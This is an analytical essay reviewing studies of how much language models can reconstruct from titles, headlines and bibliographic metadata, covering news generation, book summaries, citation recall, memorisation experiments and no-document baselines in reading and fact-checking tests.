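GPT-3 did quite well on the background, and its membership figure is close. The vote had taken place almost a year earlier, so texts about it could have been in the training data. The match on The Washington Post is less impressive than it looks, because Newser summarizes other outlets' stories and the Post is a likely choice for American national news.

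The article has the wrong side leaving the church. This contradicts both the subtitle in GPT-3's prompt and the article's own first sentence, which describes the new denomination as conservative. The people in the test also saw the subtitle, and most of them still thought a journalist had written the article, so an article evidently needs very little accuracy to pass as real.

In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the titles and journals of 50 medical papers and had it write the abstracts. Four of the researchers judged a mixture of real and generated abstracts without knowing which was which. They recognised 68 per cent of the generated ones and mistook 14 per cent of the real ones for generated. The prompts also contained a link to each paper, but this version of ChatGPT could not open links.

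The study is more useful than GPT-3's test in one respect, because it compared a fact, the number of patients. ChatGPT made up these numbers, but they tended to be large where the real ones were large. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.76, so the real numbers account for about 58 per cent of the variation in the invented ones. Gao, Howard and colleagues explain that ChatGPT had learned from its training data that a study of hypertension needs many more patients than one of a rarer disease such as monkeypox.

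This is probably mostly inference, because the papers appeared in late November and December 2022 and ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. Some recall is still possible, since researchers often announce how many patients they plan to enrol in a medical trial years before they publish the results. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the numbers match, because it would be the same if every invented number were three times too large. Someone who needed to know how many patients a trial had would get a reasonable order of magnitude but the wrong number.

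Naming the journal in the prompt helped less than one might expect. Only 8 of the 50 abstracts had that journal's headings, although a publisher's name should reveal its house style.

In newer tests, how well people can spot AI writing has depended mostly on who is reading. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had GPT-4o and other models write articles from a title, subtitle, length and publication. Readers with little experience of chatbots did about as well as chance. Five people who often used them for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. They relied mainly on words common in AI writing, such as "crucial", and on formulaic sentences and structure. An accurate article could have the same features, so recognising it as AI-written doesn't show that it contains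 factual errors.

Accurate texts do not necessarily look more human, either. In *Confidence without consensus* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), three AI models wrote abstracts of urology papers from the full text without the titles, and were told to use only the data provided. Urologists recognised 49.3 per cent of these as AI-written. That is lower than the 68 per cent for ChatGPT's abstracts with invented data, but the models and readers were different, so the gap can't be attributed to accuracy. The urologists also rated the AI and human abstracts as equally credible.

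Other studies compare only form. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that the grammatical constructions in text from several Llama models were at least as similar to those in real New York Times text as The Wall Street Journal's were. A model can match a newspaper's grammar in this way even if it makes up the entire story.

### Counting the facts that match

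To find out how much of an article a model can reconstruct, one would list the facts in both versions and count the matches. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which proposes a way to grade long answers, distinguishes two measures. *Factual precision* is the share of the generated text's claims that are correct. *Factual recall* is the share of the facts it should contain that it does contain. For a reconstruction, those are the facts in the original. ("Coverage" is a better word here, since recall also means retrieval from memory.)

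Precision and coverage can differ widely. A model that writes only "The Methodist church plans to split" has perfect precision and almost no coverage. GPT-3's longer article covers the split and, roughly, the earlier vote. It omits the $25 million, the church assets that departing congregations can keep, the mediator Kenneth Feinberg, and the approval still needed from the church's conference.

No published study seems to have done this count for news articles that a model wrote from headlines published after its training cutoff. The closest studies each leave out part of it.

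In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from only the subject's name. They had another model extract up to ten claims from each article and check them against Wikipedia. For GPT-5 mini, Wikipedia supported 68.4 per cent of the claims on subjects that it covers, contradicted 1.2 per cent, and did not contain enough information to verify the other 30.5 per cent. The check measures precision but not how much of the Wikipedia article the model reproduced. It also mainly tests what models remember, since they usually train on Wikipedia and many pages that repeat it, whereas they have no such training data for an event as recent as yesterday's council meeting.

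The 30.5 per cent would be a bigger problem for news, because a real article seldom contradicts an invented detail. If a model adds a worried parent outside the Northfield library, the real article will not mention her. Counting only contradictions would therefore make a largely invented article look quite accurate.

In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 51 recent research papers. They then scored how well the new versions covered the key points of the originals and sorted every claim as supported, contradicted or neither. The agents had much more than metadata: an overview averaging 463 words, the figures and tables, the references with their abstracts and, where available, the code. Even so, Claude Code averaged more than ten serious contradictions per paper, and Codex about three. Coverage averaged between 3.3 and 3.9 on a scale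 from 1 to 5. The same method would work with only a title as input, though the results would presumably be much worse.

The large collections of machine-written news that researchers have built to test AI detectors may understate what a model can reconstruct. *OpenTuringBench* (2025), for example, prompts the model with the headline, category and date, and instructs it to replace placeholders such as names and places with "contextually appropriate and fictitious details". A model that follows this instruction will make up a name even when it could have supplied the right one.

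The headline experiments also provide little evidence about bylines, because none of them included the reporter's name in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues used the headline alone, OpenAI added the subtitle, and Russell and colleagues added the publication. To test the byline's effect, researchers would need to generate each article with the real byline, with another reporter's and with none, then count how many facts in each version match the real article.

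## Recalling books and papers from title and author

A model that writes a news story from its headline mostly has to infer what happened. With a famous novel, it can also recall the book itself or the many texts about it. The title and author identify the work, but how much of it the model can reproduce depends on the work, the model and the part requested.

### Book summaries from memory

In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can summarize a book as well from memory as from its full text. They chose 25 classics, from *A Doll's House* (under 30,000 words) to *The Count of Monte Cristo* (close to half a million), and two models that can take in a whole book at once, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote five summaries of every book from its title and author, and five more from the complete text. For the second set,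 the researchers left the title and author out of the prompt and told the model to ignore anything it already knew about the book.

A judge model then compared each of the five summaries from memory with each of the five from the text, for 25 pairs per book. A pair scored 1 if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the summary from the text was, and 0 if they were equal, so a book's total could range from −25 to 25. Both models judged their own summaries and each other's. Fu and her colleagues also repeated the experiment at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

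The full text won on average for every combination of writer, judge and temperature, and many books scored below −20. Four books were exceptions.

| Book | Result | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Ulysses* | Memory won in most combinations, but the scores changed a lot with temperature | The plot is hard to follow in the text |
| *The Count of Monte Cristo* | Above 20 for some combinations | Models often miss material in the middle of a very long input |
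| *The Divine Comedy* | 19 to 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, −3 to −25 when GPT-4.1 did | Some of Gemini's full-text summaries were incomplete |
| *Hamlet* | The same ranges as *The Divine Comedy* | Plays and poems did relatively well from memory in general |

Fu and colleagues conclude that models sometimes summarize a work better from memory than from its full text. But the score compares the two summaries, so the one from memory can also be rated better because the other is bad. This clearly happened with *The Divine Comedy*. Gemini tended to summarize texts chapter by chapter, the poem has many chapters, and some summaries were incomplete even though Gemini had not reached its output limit. When GPT-4.1 summarized the poem, the summary from the full text was rated better.

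The judges also compared the summaries only for completeness. They had to pick the summary with events or characters "missing in the other" without having the book, so an invented event would have counted in a summary's favour. The researchers read samples for the four exceptional books and generally agreed with the judges, but they report no count of errors. The summary from memory also came first in every comparison, so a judge biased towards the first text would have raised all the scores. The scores reflect only how often each summary won, so a score of −25 could mean that the summaries from memory left out half the plot, or that they left out one minor character every time.

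The experiment compares memory alone with memory plus the text, rather than with reading alone. A model given the text of *Hamlet* will recognise it, and an instruction to forget the play can't remove it from the model's weights.

*Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same researchers, gives a better idea of how much a summary from memory gets wrong. Six models summarized 50 well-known books from title and author. All six then graded every summary from 1 to 10 against the one on SparkNotes, a study-guide website. A 5 means the summary covers about half of the core elements, and a 7 means it covers all major events and characters but simplifies subplots. Gemini 2.0 averaged 7.9 and GPT-4o-mini 7.5. The two weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both averaged 5.9.

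The grades depend heavily on the judge. Mistral gave an average of 8.8, while Gemini and GPT-4o-mini gave 5.4, so the exact numbers mean little. The judges' written explanations are more useful:

- GPT-4o-mini's summary of *Catch-22* (7 out of 10) had Yossarian's attempts to get out of the war, Milo's black-market business and the escape to Sweden. It left out the death of Snowden, which is probably the most important event in the book.
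- Llama's summary of *Brave New World* (5 out of 10) married Lenina to Henry Foster, made John the leader of his tribe and had an invented ending. It omitted John's suicide.
- A small DeepSeek model's summary of *The Man in the High Castle* (1 out of 10) was about an amateur scientist called Franklod Farnsworth who builds a time machine.

Coronado-Blázquez thinks that the DeepSeek model drew on the television series, although the prompt had ruled out adaptations. Franklod Farnsworth does not appear in either version. The judge, Llama, also seems to have confused the two versions, since it criticised the summary for not mentioning "the film" *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, which is a film in the series but a novel in Philip K. Dick's book.

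An automatic measure of similarity in meaning barely distinguished good summaries from bad ones. It gave every model about 0.9 out of 1, because a wrong summary of *Brave New World* still has the right characters and vocabulary. Someone using this measure to test which books a model knew would conclude that it knew all of them.

The models may also have been recalling summaries rather than the books themselves. They did no worse on long books than on short ones, as one might expect if they relied mostly on other people's summaries. SparkNotes, the study guide used as the answer key, was probably in the training data, so a high grade may partly reflect recall of the guide.

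### More exposure, better recall

These books are the easiest case because they are famous. Far less has been written about most documents. Most model developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count how often a given work appears or is mentioned in it. For academic papers, researchers use citation counts as a substitute. A paper with 10,000 citations appears in at least 10,000 reference lists, and probably in many blog posts and lecture notes.

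Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, with full bibliographic details. Of the 100 records, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one mistake, and 17 matched no paper at all. For the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. A fitted curve crossed its midpoint at about 90 citations, and from about 1,250 citations records tended to be nearly perfect. (The second threshold is rough. It is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster that Niimi picked out on a graph.)

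GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals only at around 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi explains that people mention titles and first authors in all kinds of text, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. A model can therefore know some details of a paper without knowing others. However, the order in which the details became reliable is partly a result of the method. Niimi identified papers mainly by their titles, so a record with a badly wrong title would have counted as an invented paper.

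Surprisingly, the accuracy of the publication year had almost no relation to citations (a correlation of 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler possible explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and gave an example record dated 2023. The four faulty records that Niimi compares with the correct ones are all dated 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The analysis of individual details also left out the 15 fully correct records, all of which had the right year. GPT-4.1 may well be able to recall more publication years than these results show.

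Models can mix up similar works even when those works are highly cited. GPT-4.1 produced a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and gave it the same authors as two real and very famous papers, "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks". The subtitle resembles those of survey papers and is identical to that of a well-known 2013 paper on representation learning, which Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote. A model that can merge two titles like this could presumably also attribute one paper's findings to another with a similar name.

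Exposure is only half of the explanation, because a larger model can retain more from the same data. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured both effects. They had 38 models list ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automatic system checked each reference against library databases and gave it a quality score from 0 to 1, which also took into account whether the paper was on the topic. For 16 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the scores roughly followed

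quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation. It gives these scores for a small and a large model:

| Model size | Topic with 100 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.25 |
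| 405 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.81 |

A model ten times as large adds 1.48 inside the brackets, while ten times as many works on a topic add 0.46. According to the formula, a tenfold larger model therefore makes up for having about 1,600 times fewer works on the topic. This comes from comparing existing models, which also differ in age and training data, so it may not hold when only a model's size is increased.

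Larger models also gave correct references to less-cited papers. The median citation count of the correct references was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Eight of the nine political science references from a one-billion-parameter Llama were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Even the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

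These scores probably overstate how well models can reconstruct a document from its title. Smith and colleagues let each model choose its references, so it could name the papers it knew best, but a model asked about a particular title doesn't have that choice. Both citation studies also tested only the references, not what the model knew about the papers' contents. A paper's title appears wherever someone cites it, but its sample size seldom does, so a model could easily learn to cite a paper without learning what is in it.

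Citation counts also can't establish that repetition causes recall, since famous papers differ from obscure ones in other ways. *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it controlled the training data. It trained models to go from a search query to the web page that people had clicked on. How much a model retained of a pair depended on how often and how late the pair appeared in training, and hardly on how many other pairs the model was trained on, up to 32 million pages. The training examples were in random order, so the effect of timing can't be due to later pairs being easier.

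### Recognising a paper without knowing its figures

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had AI models reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies and compare the results with the originals. A model that remembered the original results could have repeated them instead of reanalysing the data, so they first tested the memory of their main model, Claude Opus 4.7.

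Claude received each paper's reference and its central claim in one sentence, but no data. The researchers asked whether Claude knew the paper and, if so, what it had found, the direction of the effect, and the main test statistic and sample size. From the test statistic and sample size, they could calculate Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. For a comparison of two groups, d is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation.

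Claude said that it recalled 14 of the 180 papers, but it gave none of their effect sizes to within 0.20. When Claude had the data and could run its own analysis, it came within 0.20 of the published effect in half of the 169 studies for which it produced a usable estimate.

Recognising a paper is very different from knowing its numbers, at least for these papers. The claim in the prompt contained the gist of the finding but not the effect size, so Claude could have described the finding and its direction without remembering the study.

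Claude's score of zero on the 14 papers may include unknown values as well as wrong ones. Its instructions were to write "unknown" rather than guess, and the summary of the results does not separate the two. It seems likelier that most of the answers were unknown or incomplete, because if Claude had guessed a typical effect size for every paper, a few of the guesses would probably have been within 0.20 by luck. In the study of medical abstracts, ChatGPT's invented patient numbers followed the real ones quite well, but that prompt required a whole abstract and so gave ChatGPT little room to say it didn't know.

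The figure of 14 also relies only on Claude's own report. Claude may have known more of the papers and been cautious, or it may have found some familiar because the claim was plausible. Including a few invented papers would have helped to show which, much as Saynova and her co-authors used invented people. Holtdirk and colleagues add that earlier exposure to a study could help a model analyse the study's data even if the model can't recall the result.

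### From titles to authors, and from queries to addresses

A model can also link pieces of metadata without being able to describe any of the text. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, propose using this ability to measure a paper's impact. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions on the title, authors, method and venue of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, and compared the scores with citation counts. The correlation was real but very weak (0.15). Questions about authors best distinguished papers with many citations from those with few.

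The example question for titles, "Which of the following is the title of the paper [Paper Title]?", contains its own answer, so a model could get it right by copying. Title questions made up 27 per cent of the total, yet average scores were only 0.35 to 0.40. If the models had got every title question right, their average on the others would have been between about 0.11 and 0.18, which is worse than guessing among four or five options. Refusals would explain some of this, since they count as zero and two of the models refused nearly everything. Either the models failed a trivial question surprisingly often, or the researchers did not use the question given as the example.

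Asking a model who wrote a paper, given its title, is a sensible test of whether it links the title to the byline, but not necessarily of whether it remembers the paper. The model could choose the name it associates most strongly with the topic, or simply the most famous name. Since famous researchers tend to get more citations, this strategy would produce a positive correlation between citation count and accuracy even if the model had not been trained on the papers.

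The correlation was higher for papers from 2024 (0.19) than for those from 2023 (0.06). Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models remember early discussion of a paper, because the 2024 papers had hardly any citations when training ended. But the models' training cutoffs ran from May to December 2024, so some of these papers may have appeared too late for some of the models to have seen them, and guessing by topic and fame would work for those papers too.

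Xu and colleagues tested the reverse task, producing a web address from a search query. They compared their search system with general models that had to name the address from memory. In each query, the user wanted one particular page. Someone who types "nyt connections", for instance, wants the puzzle at `nytimes.com/games/connections`. In a sample weighted by real traffic, GPT-6 Astra named the exact page for 37.5 per cent of queries and Claude Opus 5.5 for 36.8 per cent. Both named the right site about 52 per cent of the time.

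Even the strongest models often give the right site but the wrong page. Popular pages dominate the sample, and the models did far worse on less familiar requests. Astra's rate fell to 8.4 per cent for queries absent from the search system's training data. The models probably inferred some of the correct answers rather than recalling them. For example, a model could construct the address of the Connections page from the newspaper's domain and its practice of putting puzzles under "games", without having stored the full address.

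This doesn't show what a model could say about a page from its address. A model may know exactly where a daily puzzle is published without knowing what today's puzzle contains. It may also be able to recite a speech without being able to locate the speech's official web page.

### Why the middle of a text is harder to reach

When a model fails to give a detail from a document, it may never have learned the detail, or it may have learned it but be unable to recall it from the title. To separate these cases, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 440 Wikipedia paragraphs, each labelled with an article title. They also trained it to recite 400 of the paragraphs when given the title, and tested it on the other 40.

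Given a title, the model reproduced the whole test paragraph word for word 85 per cent of the time. With arbitrary numbers as labels, such as "#123", it did so 95 per cent of the time. The wording of the label evidently did not matter for this task. The title worked as a key to a stored text, so the task tested almost pure recall.

They then asked a similarly trained model for a particular sentence, such as the third in the paragraph with a given title. Accuracy fell to 34.5 per cent, and most of the correct answers were first sentences. The test paragraphs had five sentences on average, so a model that could recite only first sentences would have scored 20 per cent. When the prompt included the paragraph, accuracy was 97 per cent, so the model could follow the instruction.

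The reason is probably that a language model learns each word as a continuation of the words before it. The title leads to the first sentence, the first sentence leads to the second, and so on, but nothing in training connects the title directly to the fourth. Two changes solved the problem almost completely:

- When the model recited the whole paragraph first and then picked out the sentence, it was right 98.5 per cent of the time.
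- When the training data also had versions of each paragraph with every sentence in turn moved to the front, it was right every time. Extra copies in the original order did not help.

Questions about facts gave a similar result. Although the model had memorised the paragraphs, it answered only 26.7 per cent of the questions exactly when given the correct title, compared with 22.0 per cent without a title and 20.7 per cent with a wrong one. It answered 59.7 per cent exactly when it recited the paragraph first, and 73.7 per cent when the text was in the prompt.

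Zhu and colleagues found the same difficulty in two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. All of these models are small by current standards. The problem may be less severe for newer models, which often write out long reasoning before they answer and could include the passage in that reasoning.

A model can recognise a paper without recalling its effect size, possibly in part because effect sizes usually appear deep in the results section. Some models have memorised a few famous books nearly word for word, but a failed summary does not prove that a book was absent from the training data.

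Famous passages from the middle of a book are probably an exception. Reviews, essays and collections of quotations reproduce them on their own, often right after the title and author, which has much the same effect as moving a sentence to the front of its paragraph. A model may therefore be able to reproduce a novel's best-known line from the title alone, but need a long stretch of the preceding text to reproduce the sentence after it.

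## Test scores when the document is withheld

Many reading tests give a language model a long document and then ask questions about it. A good score means little if the model could have answered from memory or by guessing. To check for this, testers measure a *no-document baseline*, which is the same model's score on the same questions, under the same scoring rules, without the document. The difference between the two scores is the document's contribution.

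In the baseline test, the model still has the question, often a list of possible answers, and sometimes the title. Suppose a test asks, "By how many votes did Northfield's council decide in May 2020 to keep its libraries shut?" The question contains the topic, the gist and the date, about as much as the slug did. If the options are 6–5, 7–4, 9–2 and 12–3, the first three each total eleven votes, so a model could rule out 12–3 without knowing anything about Northfield.

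A baseline score therefore reflects what the model gets from both the metadata and the questions. Measuring the title's effect separately means running the baseline with and without the title, as Zhu and colleagues did with their memorised Wikipedia paragraphs. Larger tests rarely make this comparison.

### Questions about United Nations reports

In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. For one task, GPT-4 wrote questions about single paragraphs, with answers of a word or short phrase, and people checked them. Each question has four options. Twelve models averaged 73 per cent with the report in the prompt and 31 per cent without it.

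The report therefore added 42 points. Since the models already had 31 per cent, it could have added at most 69. The share of this *headroom* that the models gained is

(0.73 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.42 / 0.69 ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent.

Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so most of the baseline score is probably luck. If the models guess evenly among the four options on questions they can't answer, they can answer about 8 per cent of the questions without the report and 64 per cent with it. Correcting for guessing leaves the 61 per cent unchanged, because it increases the gain and the headroom by the same factor.

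The questions that the models could answer without the report concerned well-known facts, such as 2030 being the target date for reducing malaria. That correct answer doesn't show that the model remembered the report, because 2030 is a good guess for almost any question about UN targets. On another question, the model chose the 2030 Agenda, the UN's well-known development programme, when the right answer was 2016, the year an initiative on strategic guidance started. Details specific to the text were much harder. One report mentioned "educational and financial obstacles", but when asked how many obstacles there were, the model answered "many" instead of "two".

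Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly relied on the supplied text. That seems right for these questions, but the researchers did not run the baseline on a second set, about pairs of paragraphs. Some published examples from that set look easier to guess. One asks what two paragraphs have in common in their approach to achieving goals, and the options are innovation, independence, collaboration and competition. Anyone familiar with UN reports would choose collaboration. Another question mentions that paragraph 28 is about climate coordination, then asks which paragraph contains a statement about effectiveness. The models also averaged 73 per cent on this set, but without a baseline we cannot tell how much of that came from reading the text.

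### Novels that models already know

For tests on well-known books, the headroom calculation is based on two false assumptions, that a perfect score is possible and that providing the text can only raise the score.

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PRELUDE*, compared their own test with four older ones: the multiple-choice InfBench and DetectiveQA, the free-answer NarrativeQA, and the true-or-false NoCha. GPT-4o answered about 100 questions from each test, first from memory and then with up to 10,000 tokens of excerpts that a search system had picked from the book. To measure how far memory alone falls short of human performance, Yu and colleagues divided the gap between the human and memory scores by the gap between the human score and the score from random guessing.

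| Test | Guessing | From memory | With excerpts | People | Room left by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfBench | 25 | 77 | 83 | 100 (assumed) | 31% |
| DetectiveQA | 25 | 50.5 | 77.4 | 94 | 63% |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 23.9 | 64.3 | 49% |
| NoCha (public part) | 50 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 97 | 36% |
| PRELUDE | 50 | 56 | 61 | 82 | 81% |

GPT-4o answered so many InfBench questions correctly from memory that the excerpts could add at most 23 points. They added 6, or 26 per cent of that headroom. A baseline this high makes the percentage very sensitive to chance. With only about 100 questions, two more correct answers would have raised it to 35 per cent, and two fewer would have lowered it to 17 per cent.

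The excerpts lowered the scores on NarrativeQA and NoCha, so the headroom figure is negative. The search system may have missed the relevant passages, and a model may rely too much on a few excerpts when it has memorized much of the rest of the book. The full text could still help, so a fairer comparison would use the whole book.

People score only 82 per cent on PRELUDE, partly because some of the answers are open to interpretation, so it matters whether a model's gain is compared with the human score or a perfect one. GPT-4o's five-point gain covers 11 per cent of the distance to a perfect score, but 19 per cent of the distance to the human score.

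PRELUDE consists of 795 invented backstories for 40 characters in 13 books, and the model has to judge whether each one fits the book. In one published example, Sirius Black spends time with non-magical people to annoy his parents before he goes to Hogwarts, which fits the Harry Potter books. The backstories are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers, but it can recall the novels.

Yu and colleagues tested eight models on the full set, once from memory and once with about 20,000 tokens of excerpts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its verdicts that are right, and averaged it over the two possible answers. GPT-4o's score rose from 57.8 to 62.9 with excerpts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.1 to 60.7. The three models that did best from memory did worse with excerpts, and the other five improved.

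Adding the excerpts clearly changed the models' answers and scores, which counts against Yu and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models rely so much on prior knowledge that they tend to ignore the text they are given. For most models, the excerpts also changed the kind of mistake. GPT-4o accepted too many backstories without the excerpts, but with them it got better at finding contradictions and worse at recognising backstories that fit. Yu and colleagues noticed models rejecting backstories over minor or debatable inconsistencies, so part of the change may come from a greater tendency to reject backstories rather than a better grasp of the book.

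The researchers also checked the models' explanations for a sample of 100 backstories. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict from memory 69 per cent of the time, but only 43 per cent of the time did it also give a valid reason. The figures for people were 82 and 79 per cent. With two possible answers, a model that knew 37 per cent of them and guessed the rest would score 69 per cent, and that 37 per cent is fairly close to the 43 per cent with valid reasons. Asking for a reason identifies lucky guesses more directly than this calculation does.

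### Customs rules that change from year to year

Very few people have written about Bangladesh's customs orders, so models should find them much harder to recall than novels. For *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about 644 of these documents, issued between 1969 and 2025. Later orders often amend earlier ones, so the right answer depends on the date. Many questions name an order by its number and date, which gave the models some metadata to use.

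Nine models answered the questions from memory, with the right documents in the prompt, and with clauses that a search system had found. Counting all models together, the results were:

- 33.9 per cent of the answers were right without any document.
- 37.0 per cent were wrong without a document and right with the correct one.
- 29.2 per cent were wrong even with the correct document.

In another 5.5 per cent of cases, not covered by these three groups, a model answered correctly from memory but incorrectly with the document. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered from memory that the Advance Rulings Rules 2016 came into force on 5 June 2016, but answered 2 June when the document was in the prompt.

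These losses lower the headroom figure if it is calculated from total scores alone. From memory, 66.1 per cent of answers were wrong, and the documents corrected 37.0 percentage points of these, or 56 per cent. A tester with only the two total scores would unknowingly subtract the 5.5 points of losses and get (37.0 − 5.5) / 66.1, or 48 per cent.

The first group includes lucky guesses as well as answers the models knew. Two of the eight question types, which make up 28 per cent of the questions, are multiple-choice or ask whether a statement is accurate. Guessing on these alone would get about 11 per cent of all questions right, so luck could explain up to a third of the 33.9 per cent, assuming the same mix of questions. The models could also infer some answers from patterns in the source. For instance, most of the dates in the published examples fall in early June, so a model that had noticed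 this would have a good chance of guessing the month.

Such habits can also mislead. In one question, the models had to put three allowances for airline crew (100, 150 and 300 dollars) in the order they came into force. Without the documents, all nine put them in order of size, inferring a plausible answer rather than recalling the real one. The government had raised the allowance from 100 to 300 dollars and later cut it to 150. With the documents, eight of the nine got the order right.

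The baseline also depends on how often a model guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 25.9 per cent from memory and 64.4 per cent with the documents, compared with 35.4 and 68.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claude seems to have gained more from the documents (38.5 points against 33.1), but Sobhani and colleagues report that it often declined to answer without them. The scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that often declines can have a lower baseline than one that knows no more but guesses. With the documents, both models gained about half of the points they had missed from memory, 52 per cent for Claude and 51 per cent for GPT-5.2.

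Sobhani and colleagues describe the 29.2 per cent as a limit on reasoning, since the models had the right text and still failed. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash was asked for the legal basis for making rules in May 2024. Both with and without the document, it named the Customs Act of 1969 instead of the 2023 Act that had replaced it. Strict marking may explain some of the failures, however, because an answer with the right substance and a slightly wrong date could score zero.

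A system that has to search for its text does even worse. In 17.3 per cent of cases, a model answered correctly when given the complete documents but incorrectly when given the clauses the search returned. A low score can therefore mean that the model never received the relevant passage, even though the document was on file.

### False statements in the question

For 116 of the customs questions, Sobhani and colleagues put a confident false statement before the question. Without a document, the models repeated the false value 65 per cent of the time and gave the correct one 14 per cent of the time. With the right document, those figures were 16 and 66 per cent.

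In one example, the false statement attributed a change in a product code to a 2015 order, and GPT-5.2 agreed. It rejected the claim when it was given the July 2016 order that had actually made the change. A misleading headline could also lead a model with no other information to accept a false claim.

Sobhani and colleagues found that models trusted a confident false premise over the official text in only about one case in six. They still conclude that models trust the premise over the text, based on strict scores that never exceeded 28 per cent for any model, even with the documents. The strict scores also require correct dates, which probably explains most of the difference between those scores and the one-in-six count.

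In another task, the models had to judge whether a statement about a customs rule was accurate. The researchers had changed one detail in about half of the statements. Without documents, the models flagged 79 per cent of the altered statements as inaccurate, but also 69 per cent of the accurate ones. Their overall accuracy was 55.6 per cent, while a program that flagged every statement would have scored 51.6 per cent.

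The models did much worse when they had to identify the error. Without the documents, they identified the altered detail in 18.6 per cent of the changed statements, compared with 49.3 per cent when they had the documents. One changed statement gave the share of passengers that customs officers may search at random as 10 per cent instead of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the statement false, but gave the date of the rules as the error, although the date was correct.

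A similar problem affects fact-checking tests, in which the question is a complete claim. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models claims to mark as supported or refuted, first alone and then with the relevant evidence. On a set of climate claims, the models were right 72 to 83 per cent of the time from the claim alone, and the evidence added only 1 to 8 points. On a set based on Wikipedia, they were right 61 to 64 per cent of the time from the claim alone, and the evidence added 14 to 20 points.

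The climate scores are weak evidence that the models knew much about the climate, because the breakdown by label implies that around seven in ten of the climate claims have the same correct answer. A program that always gave that answer would get about 70 per cent, and the weakest model got only 72 per cent. The Wikipedia claims are evenly split, so there the models scored 11 to 14 points above a constant answer. A baseline should always be compared with the best score a model could get by ignoring both the question and the document.

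### Judging papers by title and abstract

For some tasks, a paper's bibliographic record seems to be nearly as useful as the paper. The record is the paper's entry in a library database, with the title, keywords and usually the abstract. It contains far more than the metadata in the earlier experiments, since an abstract typically has 150 to 300 words and a title perhaps 12. The abstract also summarizes the body, often including the main results, so a model that does well with it has not reconstructed the paper from its title.

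Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had 12 models decide which papers to include in two literature reviews in software engineering. The models rated from 1 to 7 how well a paper met each of two criteria, and a paper needed at least 5 on both to be included. Given the title, abstract and keywords, the best model agreed with the original reviewers on 83 per cent of the papers in one review and 84 per cent in the other.

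Hida and colleagues varied what the models received for a sample of 100 papers. Removing the abstract and leaving the title and keywords consistently made the decisions worse. Adding the title or keywords to the abstract brought no reliable improvement. An abstract usually repeats what the title says.

How useful a title is presumably depends on the review's criteria. One of the reviews accepted only surveys of other research, which often have "a systematic review" in the title. It also required findings on how artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction intersect, and a title can mention both fields without indicating whether the paper has such findings. None of the models received the full papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the abstract was enough.

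Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, score the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 journals in the health and life sciences. The models used the British scale for assessing university research, which runs from one star to four. Each model scored every article five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text.

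The average scores put the 15 journals in almost the same order either way. For GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.99. The two scores could still differ for individual articles. Most of the averages cover 5,000 articles, so differences between single scores largely cancel out, and thousands of scores could change without changing the order of the journals.

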